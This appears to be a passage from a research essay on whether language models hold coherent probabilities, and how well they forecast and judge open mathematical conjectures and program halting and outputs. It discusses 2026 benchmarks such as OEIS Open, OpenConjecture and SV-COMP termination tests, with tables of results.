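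This test was easier than Li and colleagues' because of its conditions. The questions named the rival candidate instead of using the word "not". GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could always see its answer about one candidate when it was asked about the other. By default, it also reasons before answering. Even so, in 18.8% of its judgements about two results together, it rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts, which breaks another rule of probability.

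In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked every question in a new session so that models couldn't use their earlier answers. They gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a stock's recent returns, divided the next day's return into four ranges, and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either of them. A bookmaker can make about 1.1 cents from this difference by splitting a total payout of $1 equally among bets on the three events.

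The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

In further tests, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main cause of its remaining incoherence. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made it less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. So the model could produce a coherent set of probabilities when it saw the related questions together, but it didn't use such a set when it saw them one at a time. An agent that considers related facts at different points in a long task may have the same problem unless it can still see its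 earlier answers.

Some older results also suggest that coherence improves with capability. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) found that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilities for claims whose truth was unsettled. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update on new evidence more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

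### The missing test on mathematics

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's probabilities for mathematical conjectures are coherent. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) collected probabilities for 100 conjectures in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, but these were the probabilities that the model would settle each conjecture, not that the conjecture is true.

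Other work tests consistency about logical facts without using probabilities. Whether premises entail a conclusion is one such fact, and *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) notes that models can contradict themselves when asked separately about a conclusion and its negation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes models that flag an error in one proof and overlook the same error in another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether models asked to prove a theorem notice that it has been altered to make it false.

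Chess is a closer parallel, because the result of a position under perfect play is also a logical fact. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) lists rules that a chess program's evaluations should follow. For example, a position should have the same value before and after a forced move, and the same value as its mirror image if neither side can castle. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies the mirror rule to language models.

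Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how similar rules would apply to mathematics. It is equivalent to the claim that every whole number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The original implies this version because subtracting 2 from an even number above 5, or 3 from an odd one, leaves an even number that is the sum of two primes. Conversely, if an even number plus 2 is the sum of three primes, one of them must be 2, and the other two add up to the original number. A model should therefore give both versions the same probability. The conjecture also implies that every power of two above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a model should give this special case at least as high a probability. A fair test would use only relations this simple, because penalising a model for missing a deep equivalence would again demand logical omniscience.

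Researchers could test this with the benchmark in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), built from 492 open conjectures written in the formal language Lean, where negating a statement is mechanical. In separate sessions and with direct answers, they could ask a model for the probability of each conjecture, its negation, a simple reformulation, a special case and a claim that follows from the conjecture in a few steps. For each readout, they would then check whether the probabilities of the conjecture and its negation add up to one, whether the reformulation gets the same probability as the original, and whether the conjecture is ever rated more likely than something it implies.

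## Whether models are right about open conjectures

A model can be wrong about whether an open conjecture is true, or about whether it can find a proof or counterexample. The first judgement is part of its logical prior. The second is a forecast of its own success, which also depends on its skill, tools and budget. Nearly all the published evidence is about these forecasts.

The probability that a claim is true can be far from the probability that it will be settled. Someone who hasn't looked up the millionth digit of π should put the probability that it is 7 at one in ten, but a laptop is certain to settle the question. In early 2026, a mathematician could reasonably have been almost sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true and almost as sure that nobody would prove it that year.

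Write t for the probability that a conjecture is true, a for the chance that the model proves it if it is true, and b for the chance that the model refutes it if it is false. Then

P(settled) = t × a + (1 − t) × b.

If the model is equally good at proving and refuting, a equals b and t drops out of the formula. A stated 60% chance of settling the conjecture is then compatible with any belief about its truth. A researcher would learn more by asking separately for the chance of a proof and the chance of a refutation. For a coherent reasoner, t is at least the chance of a proof and at most one minus the chance of a refutation, so answers of 40% and 20% would put t between 40% and 80%.

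An agent's estimate of its chance of settling a statement also affects whether it tries. For the agent with P(S) = 0.5 that chooses between a certain 0.4 and a gamble that yields 1 if S is true, finding out whether S is true before choosing was worth 0.20. If an attempt to find out succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt teaches the agent nothing, the attempt is worth 0.20 × q. If the attempt also lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, an agent that puts q at 0.6 makes the attempt, because it values it at 0.12. An agent that puts q at 0.1 values it at only 0.02, so it chooses without trying to find out.

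### Forecasts of success on 100 conjectures

On August 12, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, listed 100 conjectures for Khaitan and colleagues. All came from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes, because the team included specialists who could judge the answers. Half were little known and half moderately well known. The model was to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. It gave each a probability between 0.50 and 0.99, then worked on all 100 until September 1. It could search the web, run calculations and use parallel copies of itself.

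The main analysis excludes thirteen conjectures. Other people had already solved six, and the model had solved two while compiling the list. Three more did not state a clear true-or-false question. For the last two, the model's answers relied on omissions in the wording. One of these concerned an equation with a parameter a. The equation holds automatically when a is zero, so the conjecture is false as written, but the intended cases remain open.

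The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes. Its Brier score was 0.351. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting 10% would have scored 0.093.

| Stated probability of success | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
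| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The model's forecasts were too high in every band, but it generally solved a larger share of the conjectures it had rated higher. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or above (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). The AUROC was 0.714.

Nine successes are too few to establish this ranking ability firmly, and they weren't independent, since one argument settled two of the conjectures and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Eight of the nine successes came from the little-known half of the list, and the ninth had a forecast of 0.50, the lowest the model could give.

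In many of the failures, the model reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated this as nearly a proof. It gave its highest forecast, 0.90, to a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove. It gave 0.85 to another that it reduced to the signs of two numbers, but it could not establish those signs. The model may have confused the probability that a conjecture is true with the probability of proving it. If the simpler statement is almost certainly true, the original conjecture is too, but the simpler statement may still be hard to prove.

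The request may also have raised the forecasts. A model asked for 100 conjectures with a chance of at least 50% can comply by writing 0.50 next to a doubtful one, and almost half of the 87 forecasts were below 0.60. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence on forecasts below 0.50 and tested only one model. They also did not report how much effort went into each problem. If more effort went into the conjectures the model rated highly, that could explain part of the ranking.

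The model put its chance of settling a conjectured inequality about certain curved surfaces at 0.55, then disproved it by constructing surfaces that violate it. The 0.55 therefore doesn't measure how strongly the model believed the inequality. The study could still support a test of such beliefs, because 12 of the 87 conjectures now have answers, including three that other people settled after the model made its forecasts.

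### Proofs and refutations in a random sample

Whereas the model in that study chose its own problems, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random, one per paper, from OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures they extracted from recent mathematics preprints. Three OpenAI models then worked on them in turn, and each later model was given the earlier attempts at the problems that were still unresolved.

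| Pass | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Counterexamples as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 35% |

Altogether, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures open. A fresh copy of the same model checked the reasoning in each answer, and 84% of the answers passed this check. The median attempt cost between about $0.40 and $1.70, depending on the pass.

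If these answers were all sound and addressed the intended claims, more than a third of the conjectures in recent papers would be false. But Jenne and colleagues suspect that many of the counterexamples depend on a slip in the wording. One conjecture in number theory failed for the trivial group, which has a single element, and another conjecture failed for a graph with a single vertex. Whoever posed these conjectures probably assumed that such cases didn't count. When Jenne and colleagues had models review the counterexamples, the models attributed "a significant portion" of those from the first two passes to imprecise wording. About 60% of the counterexamples from those passes were also objects that a specialist would routinely try. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples required a choice that was not obvious.

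The context of a conjecture is hard to extract automatically, because the assumptions may appear only in the introduction of a paper, or nowhere if specialists already know them. A model asked for the probability that such a conjecture is true might therefore assess either the literal statement or the one the author intended. The right probability could be 5% for the literal statement and 90% for the intended one.

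The dataset also included a language model's score for how likely each conjecture was to be solved in the near future. These scores predicted success only weakly, averaging 0.34 for the conjectures that the solvers went on to prove and 0.26 for those that stayed open, with a large overlap. Failed attempts often read as if a solution were close, but those containing more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass.

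### What more spending buys

OpenConjecture used language models to judge the answers. Adamczewski's OEIS Open instead accepts only answers that a computer has checked. Its 492 conjectures come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and for each one a model must produce a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. Neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate system of agents improved the results. The answers divided roughly evenly between proofs and disproofs.

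Adamczewski also recorded how much a model had spent when it settled each conjecture. The share settled rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off. If that continued from 44% at $200 per conjecture, models would settle 54% at $2,000 and 64% at $20,000, and reaching 84% would take $2 million. The trend may not hold that far, and better models will settle more for the same money. But if an agent's ability is fixed and its results follow this kind of trend, it soon reaches a point where more computation yields few additional answers, and it has to guess the rest.

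These percentages depend heavily on which conjectures a benchmark contains. The Google DeepMind team that assembled the 492 had a model choose problems that were interesting but not famous, and probably few people had tried most of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of Erdős's open problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra settled only 3% of these with a budget of $300 each. Weeks later, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page, solved many of the 68 at once. A forecast of success made in August could therefore have been right for that month's models and budgets but badly out of date by the end of October, even though the truth of the conjectures had not changed.

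A computer-checked proof settles a conjecture only if the formal statement matches the original. In the mailing-list discussion, Adamczewski (2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*) advised readers to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had settled for less than $5. One conjecture states that a sequence has a value for every positive integer, but the Lean version also covered zero, and the model "disproved" it by choosing zero. Translation errors can also make a conjecture trivially true. One conjecture in the benchmark states that two sequences agree after a shift, but the Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof took one line.

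To reduce these errors, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English and another compare the result with the original conjecture. This check caught two mistakes in earlier drafts. International Business Times reports that after the Riemann proof was announced, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis.

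### Why solved conjectures are a biased sample

In the OpenConjecture sample, 70 of the 125 answers (56%) were counterexamples. We could infer that 56% of open conjectures are false only if the models were as likely to refute a false conjecture as to prove a true one. Even if every answer is correct, two sets of 200 conjectures with very different numbers of false ones could produce the same results.

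| | If 40% are false | If 70% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False conjectures | 80 | 140 |
| Chance of refuting a false one | 87.5% | 50% |
| True conjectures | 120 | 60 |
| Chance of proving a true one | 46% | 92% |
| Counterexamples found | 70 | 70 |
| Proofs found | 55 | 55 |

The counts alone show only that at least 70 of the 200 conjectures are false and at least 55 are true, so between 35% and 72.5% are false. The lower limit drops if some of the counterexamples exploit bad wording. In OEIS Open, models left most of the conjectures open, so an even split among the 147 answers is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 85% of the conjectures being false.

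Refutations are likely to come before proofs, because one counterexample can refute a conjecture about all whole numbers, while a proof has to cover every case. Consistent with this, counterexamples made up 60% of the answers in the first OpenConjecture pass but only 35% in the third, although the third pass also used a stronger model and produced only 17 answers. In OEIS Open, disproofs were about half of all answers but only 6 of the 23 most expensive, and the five most expensive were all proofs. So the share of false conjectures may well be lower among the unsolved ones than among the solved ones.

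However, some false conjectures are very hard to refute. In 2013 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured an upper limit for each term of a sequence. According to Adamczewski, a model found that the 550,172nd term exceeds its limit. That term is at least 17,135,927, while the limit is at most 17,135,926. Checking the first few thousand terms would have given no hint of such a small and late failure. When the first counterexample is beyond a model's reach, a false conjecture stays unsolved and looks the same as a true one that nobody can prove.

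Low dimensions can mislead in the same way. Khaitan and colleagues describe a conjecture that a certain weighted measure of surface area is below 2 for every convex body, in any number of dimensions. For a cube with sides of length 2a in d dimensions, the measure equals

2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d−1),

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. In eight dimensions, no choice of a brings this above about 1.98. In nine dimensions, a = 2.4 gives about 2.01, so the conjecture is false. Someone who had checked cubes in up to eight dimensions would have had good evidence for the wrong answer.

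The same selection can distort a model's prior, because people or machines have already solved most of the problems on which developers can check its answers. A model trained on them could learn the share of true claims among solved problems and apply it to unsolved ones, where the share may be different. An agent only has to guess facts it hasn't been able to settle, so its guesses could be miscalibrated even if it had scored perfectly on every solved problem.

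### The famous results of 2026

A model's beliefs matter most where expert opinion is wrong, and in 2026 several well-known questions received answers within a few months.

| Claim | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | May 20 | False |
| Jacobian conjecture | July 19 | False |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | August 1 | False |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | August 1 | True |
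| Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth | September 8 | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | True |

The Jacobian conjecture states that if a map has polynomial coordinates and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. Adamczewski notes that Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The two results dated August 1 belong to a set of ten from OpenAI, all with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the set also included the first known non-sofic group. Whether such groups exist had been an open question since 1999.

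A forecaster who had given all six claims a 95% chance of being true would have a Brier score of 0.60, far worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. This is a reason not to treat the word "conjecture" as strong evidence that a claim is true. But six famous results cannot establish how often conjectures are false, because news coverage favours surprises and all six were problems that AI could settle in 2026.

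Models' predictions about open conjectures would be more useful if we also recorded what people believed beforehand. Most mathematicians were wrong about the unit distance conjecture and right about the Riemann hypothesis.

Navier–Stokes is a less clear case. These equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine, is whether solutions always stay smooth or the speed somewhere can become infinite, which is called a blow-up. Unlike a named conjecture, the problem doesn't come with a favoured answer. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder that seemed to approach a blow-up under the related Euler equations, as Quanta Magazine describes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a blow-up for Navier–Stokes itself, which Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called only the second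 solution of a Millennium Prize problem. A good judge of mathematical evidence might have leaned towards blow-up because of such simulations, but we can't tell from the result alone how strongly.

The expectations that people did record were mostly about whether anyone would find a proof. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never thought he would see a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that an OpenAI model proved in October. He could have thought this and still been sure that the statement was true. In August, after an earlier result by Claude on prime numbers, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This forecast may have been correct, since the November proof could have used other techniques. Also in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve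 math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. None of these statements gives a probability that a conjecture is true, so they can't be scored as forecasts of whether it is.

Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave GPT-5 five problems in combinatorial optimisation without revealing the answers they had conjectured for most of them. On one problem, GPT-5 derived a different guarantee, and when Feldman and Karbasi checked it, they found that it refuted their conjecture. GPT-5 reasoned its way to this answer, so the case is not evidence about its first guess. Withholding the conjectures was a useful precaution, because a model that knows what an expert expects may simply agree.

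### How to score beliefs about truth

No published study appears to have scored the probabilities that models assign to open conjectures being true. Such a study could now use conjectures settled after a model's training data ended. Every settled conjecture in the OEIS Open benchmark qualifies for the models tested there, because their training data predate the first published solutions. Across all of Adamczewski's experiments, models had settled 160 of the 492 conjectures by late August 2026. OpenAI's October release could add several hundred more for models whose training data ended early enough.

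Researchers would first remove conjectures whose formal version differs from what the author meant. They would then ask each model for a direct answer, so that the probabilities reflect its prior and not a new attempt at a proof. Half of the questions should negate the conjecture, because otherwise a model could score well or badly just by tending to agree with whatever statement it sees. The questions should also leave out who proposed the conjecture and which answer they favoured.

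Researchers would need to compare the model's scores with baselines. One baseline gives every conjecture the same probability, equal to the share that turned out true in a separate sample. Another could use only the proposer's name and the year. Sun alone proposed 37% of the conjectures in OEIS Open, so a model might score well by associating his style with how often he is right. Where possible, researchers should also ask mathematicians for their probabilities before showing them the answers, and compare the model's probabilities with theirs on the conjectures that most of the mathematicians got wrong.

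Related conjectures can also make a model look better informed than it is. The four most expensive answers in OEIS Open were all proofs of conjectures by Peter Bala, which state that certain terms of a sequence leave the same remainder when divided by a power of a prime. A model that believed every claim of this kind would be right about all four. Another of Bala's conjectures requires the difference between two terms to be divisible by 7^25, but Adamczewski reports a proof that it is divisible only by 7^24. Researchers could test whether a model can judge individual claims by comparing the probabilities it gives to true and false conjectures within such a family.

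The bias towards conjectures that are easy to settle would remain. Suppose a model gives each of 100 conjectures an 80% chance of being true, and 30 of them have been settled, 24 as true and 6 as false. The model looks perfectly calibrated on those 30, but anywhere from 24% to 94% of the 100 could be true, depending on the other 70. Researchers can narrow this range over time by recording a model's probabilities for all 492 conjectures now and scoring each one once its conjecture is settled. If the model's calibration worsened as answers became harder to find, its score on the easy conjectures would be a poor guide to how reliable its guesses are about facts it cannot settle.

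## Whether models can tell that a program halts or what it prints

Guesses about programs are easier to score than guesses about conjectures, because a computer can often run the program and record the answer. Some questions about programs are also questions about conjectures. For example, a program that tests each even number from 4 upward, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A model that gives the conjecture a 95% chance of being true should therefore give this program a 5% chance of halting.

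### What undecidability rules out

The *halting problem* is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing proved by contradiction that no method can solve it. Suppose a method H could. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "never halts". When D is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly if H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

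The proof rules out a method that is right about every program, but it allows good guesses about many of them. A method can avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "unknown". A method that always gives a verdict must make infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would make it perfect. The programs it gets wrong could still be a tiny share of all programs.

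A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. In some versions the tape has an end, and the computation stops if the machine falls off it. For these versions, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that an algorithm can correctly decide whether a machine halts for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the machines get larger. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) explains that this works because most of the machines fall off the tape quickly. The argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions, and that case was still open in 2015.

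### How likely a random program is to halt

A reasoner who knows only a program's length might start by estimating its chance of halting as the share of programs of that length that halt. Calude and Stay explain in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that this share depends on how the computer reads programs. On an ordinary universal machine, which can run any program, the share stays above some positive level however long the programs are. If no program may be the beginning of another, as in Solomonoff induction, the share falls towards zero as programs get longer. For one specific machine, Calude and Stay cite an estimate that about 1/√N of N-bit programs halt, which is 10% at 100 bits and 1% at 10,000 bits.

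The reasoner can also run the program for a while. Calude and Stay give the example of a small machine on which six of the eight 3-bit programs eventually halt.

| Steps run so far | Programs still running | Of these, how many will halt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The longer a program has run, the less likely it is to stop. No algorithm can compute exactly how likely for programs of every length, because that would solve the halting problem. Calude and Stay therefore assume a computable probability distribution over running times. From this they prove that for any k one can compute a time T such that a random N-bit program still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. For k = 10, that probability is less than one in a thousand.

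The result depends mostly on the assumption. Any such distribution gives little weight to very long running times, and the proof shows that the chance of halting after T is no larger than the weight beyond T. A theorem about the share of programs that halt late, with no assumed distribution over running times, could not be this strong. There are 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so if someone could compute a T after which less than one in 2ᴺ of them halted, none would halt after T. Running each program for T steps would then solve the halting problem. A reasoner can use the theorem to decide when to give up on a program, given what they already believe about running times, and that belief is itself part of a logical prior.

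Calude and Stay defend the assumption by arguing that late stopping times are unusual numbers. If an N-bit program stops at step t, then "run this program and count the steps" is a short description of t. Most large numbers have no description that short, so a program that has run for much more than 2²ᴺ steps can stop only at one of the rare numbers that have one. This is correct, but the rarity of these numbers does not by itself make halting unlikely, because a program needs only one of them to stop at.

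The method is also impractical for famous conjectures. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 7,780-bit one for the Riemann hypothesis. Even for the shorter program, the wait of 2²ᴺ steps is more than 10^2,000 steps. Designing a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis would shorten the wait, but it would provide no evidence about the hypothesis.

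### A test on 2,328 C programs

People usually write programs that are meant to finish, so the base rate for random strings of bits is a poor guide to real code. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software that checks other software. They counted a program as terminating only if it halts on every possible input, and 65.6% of the programs do.

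Sultan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasoned before answering, and used GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, as a baseline. Each model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown", and the researchers collected 20 answers per program. They scored single answers and also a voting method, which took ten answers, ignored any "unknown", and gave a verdict only if the rest all agreed.

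| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition score, single answer | 3,211 | 2,737 | −5,145 |
| Competition score, voting | 3,520 | 3,448 | 546 |
| F1 for terminating programs, single answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| F1 for non-terminating programs, single answer | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| "Unknown", single answer | 0.5% | 0.3% | 26% |
| "Unknown", voting | 3% | 8% | 30% |

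The highest possible score was 4,079. The three best specialised tools in the 2025 competition were PROTON with 3,685, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third. The comparison is rough because the tools had 15 minutes of CPU time per program and the models ran under different conditions. The score also gives equal weight to four categories of program, so the 34 programs that test arithmetic on bits count as much as the 1,822 in the largest category.

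*F1* combines the share of a model's "terminates" verdicts that are right with the share of terminating programs it identifies. The same calculation applies to non-termination, and a perfect score is 1. Always answering "terminates" would score 0.79 for terminating programs and 0 for the others. GPT-4o's 0.73 is below that 0.79, partly because F1 counts "unknown" as a mistake.

GPT-5 erred mostly on long or unusual programs. The programs it wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly judged to terminate. It made almost no mistakes on simple loops and recursion, but failed on 15% of a large group of programs that run several threads at once. The programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, in part because renaming functions and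 variables did not worsen the models' performance in a related test.

### What overconfidence costs

The competition gives 2 points for a correct "terminates" and takes away 32 for a wrong one. "Unknown" scores zero. If a program terminates with probability p, answering "terminates" is worth on average

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 0.94. A model that knew only that 65.6% of the programs terminate should therefore answer "unknown" every time. If it always answered "terminates", it would lose about 9.7 points per program.

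One wrong verdict cancels 16 correct ones, so a small amount of overconfidence is enough to turn a gain into a loss. Suppose a model answers "terminates" whenever it is 98% sure. If 98% of those programs do terminate, it gains 1.32 points per program. If only 90% do, it loses 1.4 points per program.

A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point, but only if the model also supplies a valid *witness*, a diagram of the program's states and the path that loops forever. Without one it earns nothing, while a wrong verdict costs 16 points. Only 41% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts came with a valid witness. At that rate, answering "does not terminate" beats "unknown" only if

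0.41 × (1 − p) > 16p,

which requires more than 97% confidence that the program doesn't terminate. So "unknown" is the best answer for any p between roughly 0.025 and 0.94.

GPT-5 and Claude rarely answered "unknown". Claude did so 0.3% of the time, although its ten answers conflicted on 8% of the programs. This doesn't prove that the two models were overconfident, because the prompt didn't tell them how many points were at stake. It said only that they would lose points for mistakes, that they would lose the most for a wrong "terminates", and that they should abstain if they couldn't decide confidently. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by almost 5,700 points, mostly by withholding verdicts on which its answers conflicted. For GPT-4o, the frequency of an answer over repeated samples was a better guide to its mistakes than its own choice to abstain.

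The missing witnesses show that a model can judge a fact correctly without proving it. All of GPT-5's witnesses had the right structure, so poor formatting does not explain its failures. The result may be too pessimistic, because Sultan and colleagues used one program to check witnesses, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several programs approves it. The models also did much better on short programs. On 40 of these, Claude produced a correct witness 80% of the time, and 87% of the time when it could simply state which inputs cause the endless loop, for example "x < 0 and y = 0".

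### The same question without time to think

GPT-5 and Claude had worked on each program before giving a verdict, so we can't tell from their scores what they would have guessed at first. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones. CWM, short for Code World Model, is a language model that Meta trained on line-by-line records of programs running. The test set had 230 small Python programs, half of which terminate. To get credit for "does not terminate", a model also had to name an input on which the program would run forever.

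| | Direct answer | Short written reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.48 | no reasoning mode |

Answering "terminates" every time would have scored 0.50, and none of the direct answers scored higher. Full reasoning added 0.57 to CWM's score and 0.45 to Qwen's. Either model would therefore be far less useful to an agent that had to judge such a program immediately than to one that had time for full reasoning.

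The direct scores need careful reading, because they mix two abilities. A model may sense that a program never stops but be unable to name an input that shows it. For instance, a model that classified 60% of both kinds of program correctly, but found a valid input for only a quarter of the non-terminating ones it recognised, would score

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.375.

That is almost exactly CWM's result, so its direct judgement may have been somewhat better than chance.

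CWM's score of 0.37 means that it failed to give the correct answer on at least 26% of the terminating programs. These programs make up half of the test, so getting more than 74% of them right would have put the score above 0.37 even with no credit for the rest. The failure rate is surprising because CWM had trained on more than 120 million records of Python functions, and a complete record can only come from a run that ended. CWM did not learn from those runs to assume that programs stop. Some of its failures may have been badly formatted answers.

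A good prior for this test would also be a bad one for ordinary software. Meta's team notes that real systems typically have hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every one that doesn't terminate. Suppose a model flags 90% of non-terminating loops and wrongly flags 10% of terminating ones. In a balanced test, 90% of the loops it flags really are non-terminating. With 1,000 terminating loops for each non-terminating one, the share is

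0.9 / (0.9 + 100) = 0.9%.

To measure a model's prior properly, researchers would need to ask it for the probability that a program halts, and use sets of programs that halt at different rates. A model with a good prior would be more confident that a loop ends when the loop comes from tested commercial code than when it comes from a collection of known bugs.

### Predicting what a program prints

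Running a program that halts reveals its output, so a model that has to guess the output lacks only the time to run the program. The standard test is CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. A model is given a function and an input and has to state the output.

These functions are short, but small models often give the wrong output when they answer in one step. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B was right 37.8% of the time when it answered directly. Further training on direct answers raised this to 49.3%. Models trained to write out the execution step by step did far better.

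CWM's accuracy was 66.6% when it answered directly and 94.3% when it reasoned first. It reached 87.7% when it listed the program's variables after every line, which took fewer than half as many tokens as reasoning in ordinary language. Accuracy on direct answers fell to 58.1% when Meta's team asked for the result in the format of the execution records.

Training can improve these first guesses. In a separate experiment on models with 8 billion parameters, adding execution records to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what short functions return, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The added records made no difference to how well the models fixed bugs in real software.

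*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer programs, mostly from programming contests. Each of the 400 cases had two inputs, one for a short run and one for a longer run. One program, for example, reads a string of zeros and ones and loops once per character. Its short input had 5 characters, and its long input had 1,002 and produced the output 251,502. The models had to predict the output without running any code. On the long input, they also had to give the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after it.

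| Correct answers | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
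| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

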